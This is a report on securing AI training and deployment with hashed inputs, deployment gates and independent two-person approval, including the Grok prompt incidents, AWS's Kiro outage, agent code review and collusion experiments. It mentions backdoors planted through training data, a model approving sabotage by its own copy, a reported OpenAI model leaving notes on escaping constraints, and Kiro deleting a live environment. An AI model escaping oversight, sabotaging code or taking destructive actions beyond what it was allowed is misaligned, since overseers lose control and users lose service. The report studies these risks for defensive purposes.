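Anthropic argued in 2023 that producing and deploying a model is "almost identical" to building and deploying software, and that SLSA largely carries over. The comparison is a useful starting point because a training run turns several inputs into a checkpoint, much as a build turns source code into a program. A developer can record a hash for each input and have a second person review the inputs that a person can review.

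| Input | What to record | What the second person checks |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | The exact version | The code itself |
| Settings file | Its full text and hash | Every changed value and the reason for it |
| Training data | A manifest listing each file and its hash | Sources, filters, and differences from the last version |
| Reward code | The exact version, plus the hash of any model that does the grading | The scoring rules and their results on examples |
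| Starting checkpoint | Its hash and its own record of origin | That an approved run produced it |

Reviewers can approve a huge dataset by approving one short number, the hash of its manifest. Changing even one letter in a data file changes that file's hash, which changes the manifest and therefore the manifest's hash. As with an exported checkpoint, the settings file should identify the data by the manifest's hash, not by a name such as "web-data-latest".

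A launch service can then serve as the build service. It accepts a settings file only from the protected branch, confirms that every input matches its approved hash, and starts the run in an environment where no one can alter the run by hand. Each time the run saves a checkpoint, the service signs a record of the inputs that produced it. The next stage of training identifies its starting checkpoint by hash, so the records form a chain from the finished model back to the first run. The deployment gate for models can block any weights whose chain has a gap from loading. If a quorum meets before the main run, as suggested earlier, its members can sign a single hash covering all the approved inputs.

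Reviewers of settings files need to see more than ordinary code review shows them. If a training run uses 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and an engineer changes one source's share of the data from 0.001 to 0.1, the reviewer sees only a few changed characters, but the source grows from 10 billion tokens to 1 trillion. The review tool should calculate and display that increase. Reward code has the same problem, because a reversed plus or minus sign can make it reward behavior the team wanted to discourage. The tool could run the old and new versions on the same saved model outputs and show the reviewer the cases where the scores changed most.

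The comparison with software weakens once a run has started, because a build often takes minutes and a large training run can take months. During that time, machines fail, training becomes unstable, and engineers restart from an earlier checkpoint with different settings. Each restart is in effect a new run and should have its own record and approval. Reviewers can approve a range of adjustments in advance so that engineers don't have to wake a colleague for each one. For example, they might let the engineer on duty halve the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step, but require a new approval for any change to the data or reward code.

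Repeating a training run to check it is also much harder. A second run would take about as much compute as the first, and the results usually wouldn't match exactly because of small differences in the order in which chips do arithmetic. A developer could instead use separate machines to repeat a short stretch of training between two checkpoints, then look for differences larger than expected. This might reveal that someone had swapped the dataset, but the effect of a subtle change could fall within normal variation.

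Google exempts iterative development of machine-learning code from its usual rule, saying that such work does not lend itself well to human review before deployment. It says it uses alternative controls instead, but does not describe them. The exemption seems reasonable for small experiments, where an engineer may try dozens of variations in a day. It would be a poor model for a main training run, because the code should be stable by then and a mistake is far more serious.

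### What a reviewer cannot see in data or weights

A person who reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 333,000 years to read 10 trillion words. Reviewing a large dataset therefore means reading a sample, which is a poor way to find a small number of planted documents. Suppose someone has added 500 harmful documents to a set of 1 billion, and a reviewer reads 10,000 chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one is

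1 − (1 − 500/1,000,000,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.005,

or about half a percent. Reading a million documents would raise the chance to only 39 percent. The reviewer might also read a planted document without recognizing it, since text intended to create a backdoor can look ordinary.

The second person can do more by reviewing how the dataset was built. They can read the code that collects and filters documents, and ask why a new source appeared or an existing one doubled in size since the last version. An isolated service should then run the reviewed code and sign the manifest. This protects against an insider who swaps files after the review, but not against an outsider who planted harmful text on a public website before the developer collected it, because the service will record the hash of that page as it would any other.

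A weight file is even less readable. After further training, two checkpoints may differ slightly in billions of numbers, and no reviewer could tell from those differences what the model has learned to do. Testing the model helps catch behavior that appears often, but it will probably miss a backdoor that responds to one rare phrase unless a test happens to include that phrase.

SLSA recommends that when reviewers can't read a file directly, the system show them something they can understand, such as a verified record of the file's origin. For a checkpoint, that would include the run that produced it, the approved inputs, and its test results next to those of the previous version. The approver then confirms the checkpoint's history rather than its contents. The model could still have a backdoor even if the record were complete and accurate, because the backdoor could have come in through data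 that a reviewer had approved.

Some common formats for saving models can contain code that runs when a computer opens the file. A deployment gate should accept only formats that store numbers and basic descriptions of them, so that nobody can use a checkpoint to bring in unreviewed code.

### The changes to Grok's system prompt

A system prompt is far easier to review than a dataset because a colleague can read it in minutes. Even so, the AI company xAI had two unauthorized changes to the prompts of its chatbot Grok in 2025.

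In February, users noticed an instruction telling xAI's Grok to ignore sources that said Donald Trump or the company's owner, Elon Musk, spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He said the company reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out, that Musk was not involved, and that the system was "working as it should" because users could see the prompts. In this case, the public reviewed the change, and only after it had reached users.

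On May 14, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the prompt of xAI's Grok bot, which answers posts on X. The bot then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and said its existing code review process for prompt changes "was circumvented in this incident". Newsday (2025) attributed the change to an xAI employee.

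xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, to add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. Only the added checks would prevent another change of this kind, because publication and monitoring both operate after the prompt has gone live.

The company did not explain how the person got around the review. They might have edited the prompt on a server outside the repository, used an administrator's exemption, or found some other way to make the change alone. Each route requires a different fix, so outsiders cannot judge whether the new checks blocked the one that was used. The incident shows that a review process for prompts is not enough if the service will accept an unreviewed prompt. A deployment gate would prevent this by having the servers load only a prompt whose hash matches that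 of an approved version.

xAI did publish prompts. By November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), its public repository included those for Grok 4 and for the bot on X. The same review found no such transparency for the leading models of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

But the public copy was not always complete. In July 2025 Grok produced antisemitic posts, and xAI blamed a prompt with a line about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The programmer Simon Willison found that this line had never appeared in the published prompts' history. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and Willison recommended that xAI publish each new prompt automatically at deployment. The same step could send the prompt's hash to the gate, so that the servers could not run a version missing from the public repository.

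## Approval when AI agents write, request or review changes

Most review rules assume that one person writes a change and another approves it. At AI developers, AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps) now write most of the code. By Anthropic's own count in *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company was merging as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from OpenAI and Google that put their own shares at 75 percent or more.

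An approval system that counts accounts can record two parties to a change when only one person took part, so a developer should count people instead.

| How the change came about | People involved | Who else must approve |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer directs an agent, and a colleague approves | Two | Nobody |
| An engineer directs an agent, then approves the result | One | A colleague |
| An engineer writes the change, and an agent approves it | One | A colleague |
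| An engineer directs one agent, and another agent approves | One | A colleague |
| An agent starts the work unprompted, and an engineer approves | One | A second reviewer |

### When an agent writes the change

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to rewrite part of the export service. The repository lists the agent's account as the author, so a rule that only stops authors from approving their own work would let her approve the result, even if she had told the agent to weaken the check for two signatures. Even an honest engineer is a poor sole reviewer, because if her instructions contained a mistake, she will probably review the code with the same mistake in mind.

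GitHub closes this gap for its own coding agent, Copilot. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a repository requires approvals, the person who asked Copilot for a pull request can approve it, but that approval does not count toward the required number, so someone else must approve it. In effect, GitHub treats the requester as the author. A developer that builds its own agents can do the same only if it records who started each run.

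It should also record who gave the agent further instructions afterwards. On GitHub, a reviewer can have Copilot make changes by mentioning it in a comment. A reviewer who adds code this way should count as its author, so another person has to approve it.

Some changes will have no human requester. Bodkin and colleagues quote Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, describing a stage of adoption in which Claude starts most agents and people "monitor by exception". He placed Anthropic one stage below that and moving toward it. Two people should review any change that no person requested. SLSA lets projects handle code from outsiders the same way.

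A second approver also adds less protection than before if the requester has not read the code. In ordinary review, both the author and the reviewer know the change. But the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, whom Bodkin and colleagues also quote, wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. If the engineer who directed the agent works that way, the reviewer may be the only person who has read the change. An AI developer could require both of them to read changes to reward code or to the programs that check signatures.

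Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. The team could share the knowledge, and nobody would have to explain why a model behaves as it does, since the whole field has trouble with that. If the team failed, work on that piece and any release that depended on it would stop until the team fixed the problem. Auditors would examine only a sample of changes, because examining every change would be a heavy burden.

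### The Kiro disruption at Amazon

An agent can also request or carry out an operation with an engineer's permissions. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let the company's AI coding tool Kiro make changes to a live system. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that the tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions, according to The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's account, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The engineers did not need the second person's approval that AWS would normally have required.

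Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The incident affected a single service, for tracking cloud spending, in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and no customers contacted the company about the interruption. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It argued that any developer tool or a person working by hand could have caused the same problem, and that it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. After the incident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access.

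The newspaper also reported a second outage, involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon first said this incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. It later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

The two sides disagree about whether to blame the tool, but their accounts of the approvals are compatible. One engineer had enough access to delete a live environment without a second person's approval. Amazon is right that the engineer could have done this by hand, though she would at least have known she was doing it. An agent can choose deletion as one step in a repair and finish before the engineer notices. Excessive permissions that caused no trouble for years may therefore become dangerous once an agent can use them.

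Amazon also said that Kiro requests authorization by default before it acts. This helps prevent surprises, but if the engineer who started the agent also answers the request, only one person has approved the action.

In March 2026 Amazon faced similar questions about outages on its retail website. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quoted a briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. The company said that only one incident involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code (Roytburg, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, 2026). In the incident that involved AI tools, an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent drew from an outdated internal wiki.

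If Amazon's account is correct, a person made the change, so a rule for AI-written changes would not have applied. This is a good reason to base approval requirements on what an operation can do, whether a person or an AI performs it. A label such as "AI-assisted" is also easy to leave off.

### Giving each agent its own identity

The Kiro case suggests a design rule: an agent gets its own identity and never inherits a person's right to skip approval.

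An agent with its own identity signs in under its own account, and the log records both the agent and the person who started it. The system then allows an operation only if both have permission for it. An engineer who can delete test and production environments can start an agent that can delete only test environments. If she starts an agent with more access than she has, she does not gain the extra access.

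An agent should not inherit an engineer's emergency access, administrator's exemption or unexpired time-limited approval. To perform an operation on the developer's two-person list, the agent should submit a request, and someone other than the person who started the agent should approve the exact operation. The agent must also be unable to use the engineer's logged-in session, because it could then act as her. Requiring her to touch a physical security key for each sensitive request helps prevent this, provided she does not touch it out of habit.

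GitHub applies part of this rule. Its *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that the platform treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project when it proposes a change. Automated jobs that could access passwords and other secrets do not run on the agent's changes until a person approves them. Since March 2026, however, repository administrators have been able to waive that approval to get test results faster. Because the waiver loosens a safeguard, an AI developer should require a second person's approval to turn it on, at least for any repository whose jobs can access keys or weights.

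Separate identities for agents also make it easier for one person to control two accounts, since an engineer can have one agent request an operation and another approve it. The system should trace each agent back to the person who started it and reject the approval if the same person started both.

### When an agent reviews the change

In 2025, Anthropic used Claude in routine code review, partly to speed up checks of minor updates to pull requests that a colleague had already approved. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) introduced a product that sends a team of agents to look for bugs in each pull request. The company was already running it on nearly all of its own pull requests. Anthropic said it needed the product because code output per engineer had grown 200 percent in a year and many pull requests were getting "skims rather than deep reads".

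In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes Claude as "primary creator and reviewer", with human engineers directing the work and "owning final approval". Anyone assessing such an arrangement should ask whether the engineer who directed a change can also give final approval.

An automated reviewer can read every change at any hour and apply the same checks to each one. According to Anthropic's figures, reported by InfoQ (2026), its tool takes about 20 minutes per review, and the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16 to 54 percent after the company adopted it. The tool found an average of 7.5 issues in changes of more than 1,000 lines. Engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of its findings as incorrect.

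The last figure measures false alarms. It gives no information about flaws that the tool missed, which matter most when the same model wrote the code. Invented numbers show why. Suppose an agent's changes contain 50 flaws, of which 40 are slips and 10 come from something the model misunderstands. A second copy of the model catches 90 percent of the slips but only 10 percent of the misunderstandings, so it misses 4 + 9 = 13 flaws. A human reviewer catches 60 percent of both kinds and misses 20. The human is the worse reviewer, but if the two make their errors independently, together they miss only about 5:

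40 × 0.1 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 5.2.

Running the model three times instead would still leave about 7, even on the generous assumption that the runs are independent. With these numbers, adding a mediocre human helps more than running a good model two more times, because the human misses different things.

Deliberate sabotage makes the problem worse, because if a model would write a harmful change, a copy of it might approve it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* repeats a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's constraints. An outsider who hides misleading instructions in a file could also fool both copies with the same text.

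Using a different company's model as the reviewer should reduce shared errors, though models trained on much the same public text probably still share some. It would also expose sensitive code to a competitor unless the developer can run the model on its own machines. Carlucci and colleagues warn that ordinary variation in how people work can gradually erode the independence of safeguards. For instance, a team might switch its reviewer to the in-house model to save money without noticing that it has removed the independent check.

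Anthropic's tool does not approve pull requests, but GitHub's Copilot now can. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot give an approval that counts toward the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The feature is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to chosen file paths. If a repository requires one approval and Copilot may supply it, an engineer can write a change and merge it with no other person involved.

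An agent's approval should therefore never count as the second person's for operations on the two-person list, though an agent can still block a change or send it back. Agent review is a clear improvement for the many changes that a developer has exempted from human approval, because they would otherwise take effect without any review.

### What 802 developers' pull requests show

The best evidence on what happens to human review when AI writes code comes from an ordinary mid-sized software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then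 the company was labeling about 90 percent of them as AI-written.

Total volume grew faster, to 3.1 times the baseline, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share of pull requests on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while the share that a person approved without writing anything stayed at about half.

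Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives rough counts for every 100 pull requests in early 2025. The last column adds up to slightly more than 310 because the published shares are rounded.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved silently | 50 | 155 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

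People at the company commented on more pull requests than before, but the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Someone who approved a change without commenting may still have read it carefully, but the records do not show whether they did or approved it out of habit.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 percent of merged pull requests written by a person with AI in open-source projects received no review or comment from anyone else. The share is probably lower at companies, because many open-source projects have only one active maintainer.

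The firm saw no sharp drop in quality. The share of pull requests the company merged fell slightly, from 91 to 85 percent, and the share that reversed an earlier change also fell a little. After merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality, and the data don't support a stronger claim. A steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because a more lenient review also lets changes through. Reverts are more informative, since bad code that passes review should lead to more of them. But the number of reverts per developer rose, and their share fell only because total volume rose faster. Reverts also miss defects that nobody has found yet and code that works today but will be hard to maintain. Another explanation that fits the data is that silent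 approvals had never caught many defects.

Flat revert rates offer almost no reassurance to an AI developer worried about insiders. Engineers revert changes that they notice are broken, while a saboteur would write a backdoored change to work normally until someone triggers the backdoor. One such change among 196,212 would not move any of these rates. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests may go in without human review and to track which code people have stopped reviewing. An AI developer should check whether that unreviewed code includes the export service, the reward code or the approval system itself.

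## Choosing independent approvers and guarding against collusion

An engineer who wants to export weights for a bad purpose needs someone to approve the request. How hard it is to get approval depends largely on who picks the approver and on what honest colleagues do when she asks them.

### The odds of finding an accomplice

Suppose a developer has 50 eligible approvers, and each has a 1 percent chance of being willing to collude, independently of the others. The 1 percent is invented, since nobody knows the real figure. The chance that at least one of them is willing is

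1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39.

A requester who can choose her approver, and who knows her colleagues well enough to ask the right one, succeeds about 39 percent of the time. If the system picks an approver at random, a single request succeeds 1 percent of the time.

She can try again, but each failed attempt gives an honest approver something to report. Suppose exactly one of the 50 is willing, and an honest approver reports her with probability r. If she keeps submitting requests until she succeeds or someone reports her, her chance of success is

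0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98r).

Averaging over the possible numbers of willing approvers, including none, gives these results:

| Honest approvers who report a bad request | Requester's eventual chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| 1 in 100 | 28% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% |
| 1 in 2 | 2% |
| All | 1% |

Random assignment therefore does nothing against a persistent requester if her colleagues refuse without reporting her. Even occasional reporting makes a large difference. The table also assumes that honest approvers recognize and refuse bad requests, but an approver who approves without reading helps her as much as an accomplice would.

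### Approvers who share a manager or a laptop administrator

On the same assumptions, two randomly chosen approvers would both be willing to collude on only about one in 10,000 requests. But colleagues are rarely that independent. If the two are on the same team, and the second has a 20 percent chance of being willing when the first is, the figure rises to one in 500.

A cause that affects everyone at once is worse. Say there is a 0.5 percent chance that a manager orders the whole team to approve something improper, and that the team obeys. With k approvers from that team, the chance that all of them go along is

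0.005 + 0.995 × 0.01ᵏ.

The risk is 1.5 percent with one approver, 0.51 percent with two and 0.50 percent with three. The third approver barely reduces it, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the manager.

Shared equipment can undermine approvers' independence even if no one colludes. If one administrator can install software on every approver's laptop or reset every approver's password, an attacker who takes over that administrator's account may be able to approve as any of them. A common employer also links the approvers, since it can dismiss them all or change their instructions.

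### The Ronin theft

In March 2022, thieves took about $600 million in cryptocurrency from Ronin, a network used by players of the online game Axie Infinity. According to Fortune (2022), any withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine validators, which are computers that each hold a signing key. The game's maker, Sky Mavis, controlled four of the nine, so a thief who obtained the company's keys needed only one more signature, rather than having to defeat five separate holders.

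The Block, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that the thieves got in by sending one Sky Mavis engineer a fake job offer as a PDF, which installed spyware when he downloaded it. From there they reached all four of the company's validators.

The fifth key belonged to Axie DAO, a community organization associated with the game. In November 2021, Sky Mavis had taken a shortcut to cope with heavy traffic. It stopped using the shortcut in December, but The Verge Today reported that nobody revoked the permissions behind it and that the thieves used them to reach Axie DAO's validator.

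*Back to Building*, the Ronin network's own account of the theft, says the thieves forged two withdrawals totaling 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital coin. Ronin had no proper system for tracking large outflows. The theft was discovered six days later, when a user couldn't withdraw money.

Ryan Spanier of Kudelski Security blamed the Axie Infinity hack on how the keys were distributed. He said the attacker "only truly had to compromise one organization", according to SC Media's *Significant Axie Infinity hack examined*.

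To find this weakness before an attacker does, a developer can list everyone who could use each approver's key or account, including administrators and holders of old permissions, and then find the smallest number of people or organizations whose compromise would satisfy the quorum. Ronin's quorum required five keys. Two organizations together owned enough keys to meet it, but one of them could use all five. The list needs regular updating, because temporary permissions like the one Axie DAO gave tend to remain in place after they are no longer needed.

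After the theft, Sky Mavis said it would require eight of the nine validators. Under that rule, the thieves' five keys would have been three too few. A higher threshold also makes it harder to gather enough approvals. If the holders were people who could each respond 90 percent of the time, they could assemble eight of nine only 77 percent of the time. The Block's *Sky Mavis plans to become a 'zero-trust organization'* (2022) also reported a plan for 100 validators. More validators help only if different organizations run them and none can sign for the others.

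### Experiments on pairs and bribes

In laboratory games, people's honesty depends partly on whom they work with and who gains, but the arithmetic treats willingness to collude as a fixed trait.

Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, had pairs of participants in Germany play a dice game. Player A rolled a die in private and reported a number. Player B saw the report, rolled in private, and also reported a number. If the numbers matched, each player earned that many euros, and otherwise neither earned anything. Honest players would match in about 17 percent of rounds. Over 20 rounds, the 20 pairs reported matches 81.5 percent of the time. People who played both roles alone also lied, but less, reporting matches 55 percent of the time.

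In another version, B received one euro per round whatever happened. Matches fell to about 42 percent, still more than twice the honest rate, so some players lied purely for their partner's benefit. Fixing A's pay instead of B's reduced matches by about as much, even though only B could complete a match.

Dishonesty was also correlated within pairs. In the main version, five A players reported a six in every round, and all five of the B players paired with them reported a match in every round. In the other 15 pairs, only five B players reported a match in every round.

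An approver is much like player B, since she sees what the requester submitted and decides whether to complete it. If both earn a bonus when a model ships on time, both gain from her approval. Paying the approver the same whether or not she approves should weaken that incentive, though the game suggests it would not remove every reason to help a colleague.

Weisel and Shalvi got similar results when they repeated the game with 236 people in the United Kingdom, and doubling the payoffs did not change how often people lied. In *The collaborative roots of corruption?* (2017), Wouda, Bijlstra and colleagues independently repeated the main version. They found a smaller effect in the same direction, according to *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*.

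*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schickora, 2011) tested the two-person rule more directly, with 192 participants in Munich. A briber could offer money to an official, who decided whether to accept it and then whether to do the favor. The favor gave the briber 16 units and cost the official 4, while the public lost 24. In some sessions one official decided alone, and in others two had to agree. If the two still disagreed after seeing each other's choices and chatting for a minute, the honest choice stood, so either could veto the deal.

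If each official had a 25 percent chance of going along and the two decided independently, a veto should cut corrupt deals to about 6 percent. The results were very different:

| Who decided | Corrupt deals |
|---|---|
| One official | 25% |
| Two officials, each receiving the full bribe | 47% |
| Two officials, splitting the bribe | 42% |

When two officials initially disagreed about a deal, it still went through 73 percent of the time if each received the full bribe, and 53 percent of the time if they split it. The officials mentioned harm to others in only about 12 percent of their chat statements, while in most they argued for continuing to receive the briber's money.

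Both officials favored the deal from the start in 24 percent of cases with full bribes and 22 percent with split ones. If a first refusal had been final, and nobody had changed their behavior in response, two officials would have been about as corrupt as one. That would be much better than 47 percent, but still far above 6 percent.

The experiment did not isolate the effect of persuasion, although persuasion is the obvious explanation. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018) compared pairs of officials who could talk to each other with pairs who could not, and found no significant difference. It is a student's seminar paper, so it is weak evidence either way.

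Adding a second person does not always make bribery worse. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) tests the two-person rule on the briber's side. The rule made no difference when people played the game once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

A person who can expose wrongdoing may do more to prevent it than one who shares the decision. In *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*, Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries. Bribery fell substantially when a separate monitor was present, which they attribute to people expecting the monitor to expose them.

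However, *Can Honesty Oaths, Peer Interaction, or Monitoring Mitigate Lying?* reports that pairs lied at least as much as individuals, even when one member was assigned to monitor the other. The monitor was even paid separately, according to *Dealing with Opportunism*, a thesis that covers the same experiments. This experiment and the one in which monitoring worked differ in too many ways to say why their results conflict.

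In the thesis, an honesty oath reduced lying more than either a second person or a monitor did. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* also found that oaths helped. A developer could have approvers sign a short statement that they have checked the request and have no stake in it. Signing takes seconds and might make an honest person pause, but it is unlikely to stop someone who has already agreed to a theft.

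### How far the games carry over

These percentages are not estimates of how many AI company employees would collude. Schickora's participants earned between 4 and 25 euros, plus a small show-up fee. They were anonymous and unvetted and did not risk prison, whereas an employee who helps steal model weights risks her career and freedom.

The broader evidence also suggests that laboratory experiments overstate the problem. *Collaborative dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) pooled 87,771 decisions by 10,923 participants. People were more dishonest together in the laboratory than in field studies, and more dishonest when it harmed nobody else. But they were also more dishonest when the financial incentives were high, and a state that wants a frontier model can offer far more money than any experimenter.

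The games are more useful as warnings about how to arrange approvals. An approver who shares the requester's reward has a reason to say yes, and one who has refused may give in if the requester can keep arguing. Fixing both problems takes little effort compared with the losses they could cause, so the evidence does not have to be very strong to justify it.

### Letting the system choose

Random assignment prevents a requester from choosing her approver only if she cannot influence the draw. Suppose she has one accomplice among 50 approvers and can withdraw a request after seeing who received it. Within 35 draws, she has a better than even chance of reaching the accomplice, and the other approvers may have seen nothing worth reporting. The system should therefore keep the same approver when someone withdraws and resubmits a request, and it should log withdrawals.

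A requester with an accomplice could also wait for a night when the accomplice is one of only two people on duty. For operations that can wait days, such as most exports of model weights, the system can hold the request until enough approvers, say ten, are available. If the chosen approver does not answer in time, the system should pick the replacement.

Choosing approvers at random can slow approval, because the approver may not know the project. A colleague at the next desk may already know it and answer in five minutes, while a randomly chosen approver may need an hour to understand it. That delay is acceptable for a monthly export but would burden a team that submits several requests a day.

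### Rotating approvers and separating reporting lines

Rotating approvers, as NIST advises, makes it harder for a requester and an approver to build a corrupt relationship, but it also brings a patient insider into contact with more people. If a developer keeps the same five approvers all year, the chance that at least one is willing to collude is 4.9 percent on the earlier assumptions. If it uses a new group of five each quarter, the insider meets 20 approvers over the year, and the chance rises to 18 percent. Rotation therefore works best when the system also chooses which member of the current group handles each request. New approvers also need training and are more likely to miss something in their first weeks.

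An approver from a different reporting line answers to a different manager, who ideally has no stake in the requester's deadline. This guards against a manager who pressures a whole team, and it makes skepticism less awkward. In experiments by Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022), people rated leaders who checked their subordinates less often as more moral, trustworthy and competent, and felt closer to them. They also trusted those leaders more in a later game played for money. The experiments studied leaders and subordinates, so extending the result to peers is a guess. But an engineer who questions a teammate's request probably risks some goodwill, and someone in another department risks less.

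Two people who report to different managers may still be married or have founded a company together, so approvers should have to declare close ties and step aside. Separate reporting lines also do not help when the pressure comes from the chief executive, because all the lines meet there.

### Approvers from security and from outside

A security employee has little to gain from a product launch and has a professional reason to ask questions. The developer can also vet and monitor a small group of approvers more closely than a large one. In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues call for verified interviews with custodians and their references, and for suspending custodians' access when signs of risk emerge.

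A small group has another advantage if requesters can choose their approver. The chance that at least one approver is willing to collude falls from 39 percent with 50 approvers to 4.9 percent with five. If the system chooses at random, the size of the group does not change the odds for a single request. But an attacker can more easily identify and threaten the members of a small group, as the Brink's-Mat robbers did. A small group is also overworked sooner, and security staff may know little about model training. Security staff who also administer the approval system should not approve requests that would change it.

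An approver from another organization is even more independent, because the developer's managers cannot promote or dismiss them. ICANN relies on such outsiders for the internet's root key. An AI developer would have to show its outside approver confidential plans, pay for their time, and find someone who will answer when needed. Being paid also makes the approver dependent on the developer, especially if the developer can end the contract after an unwelcome refusal. A fixed term with fixed pay would reduce that risk. Unlike Axie DAO, the outsider must keep control of their own approval, and they should not gain access to the model weights.

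### Protecting a refusal

A junior engineer who receives a request from a director may know it looks wrong and still approve it. A written right to refuse helps her only if refusing has no bad consequences, so her managers should not count refusals against her in performance reviews. A requester who disagrees can appeal to someone outside both reporting lines, who sees the refusal and the reasons for it. The system should not simply assign another approver, and the requester should not be able to negotiate in private, because the officials in Schickora's study often gave way.

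This will delay some legitimate work. One overcautious approver could hold up an export for a day, and a developer under deadline pressure will be tempted to let requesters try someone else. A guaranteed response time for appeals is better, because it limits the delay without letting requesters look for a more lenient approver.

Honest approvers also need an easy way to report an attempt to recruit them. Some will come forward only after they have approved something improper and the requester has asked for more. Leib, writing in Scientific American, suggests policies that forgive whistleblowers for their own part in the dishonest acts they report. Without such a policy, an approver who has made one bad decision has a strong reason to keep protecting the requester. Forgiveness can look like a reward for misconduct, so a developer might limit it to people who come forward before an investigation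 starts.

### When the independent approver does not understand the request

Most of these measures move the approver further from the requester's work, which makes it more likely that the approver will miss something. Invented numbers show how much this matters for different operations. Suppose an honest colleague with the right expertise catches 60 percent of deliberate flaws in reward code and 95 percent of improper exports. An honest employee from a distant team catches only 10 percent of the flaws but 90 percent of the exports, because the approval screen shows a readable destination and reason. With 50 eligible approvers, each with a 1 percent chance of colluding, the chance of stopping a bad request is:

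| Approver | Flaw in reward code | Improper export |
|---|---|---|
| Expert colleague, chosen by the requester | 36% | 57% |
| Expert colleague, chosen at random | 59% | 94% |
| Distant employee, chosen at random | 10% | 89% |

For reward code, an expert chosen by the requester is still a better approver than a distant employee who cannot follow the code. For exports, a distant employee does nearly as well as a randomly chosen expert and much better than an expert chosen by the requester. A developer can therefore require distant approvers for exports, but it should choose code reviewers who know the subject.

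The table leaves out the case where a manager pressures a whole team. The expert colleagues may then all approve, and only someone outside the team is likely to object. For the most dangerous operations, a developer can require approval from both an expert colleague and someone outside the team, though each request then takes two people's time. The expert checks whether the change does what its description claims. The approver from outside the team checks the reason for the change, whether the system really chose the expert, and whether anyone pressured the expert to agree.

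Independent approvers are hardest to find on specialist teams. If only four people understand the reward code and one of them writes a change, random assignment can only pick one of three close colleagues, who probably all report to the same manager. The developer can train engineers from other teams to review that code, which might take each of them several hours a month. Until then, it should not count a review by one of those three colleagues as an independent check.

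## Keeping approval from becoming a formality

Even an independent approver who can understand a request may approve it without reading it. Suppose five approvers share the 20 requests a day on the short list of operations. Each handles about 1,000 requests a year and spends about 250 hours on them. If one request in 1,000 is bad, which is probably far too high, a careful approver spends those 250 hours to catch one. For the other 999, a careless approver sees the same result, since the work goes ahead and nobody complains, and he may never learn that he approved a bad one.

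Refusing a request also causes trouble for the approver sooner than approving one does. A requester whose legitimate work is late will complain the same afternoon, while a theft may take months to discover. The experiments by Karg and colleagues suggest that a careful approver may also lose some goodwill.

The two people also rely on each other. The requester may submit rougher work because somebody will check it, while the approver assumes that the requester, who knows the work better, has already checked it.

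### When a second approver makes things worse

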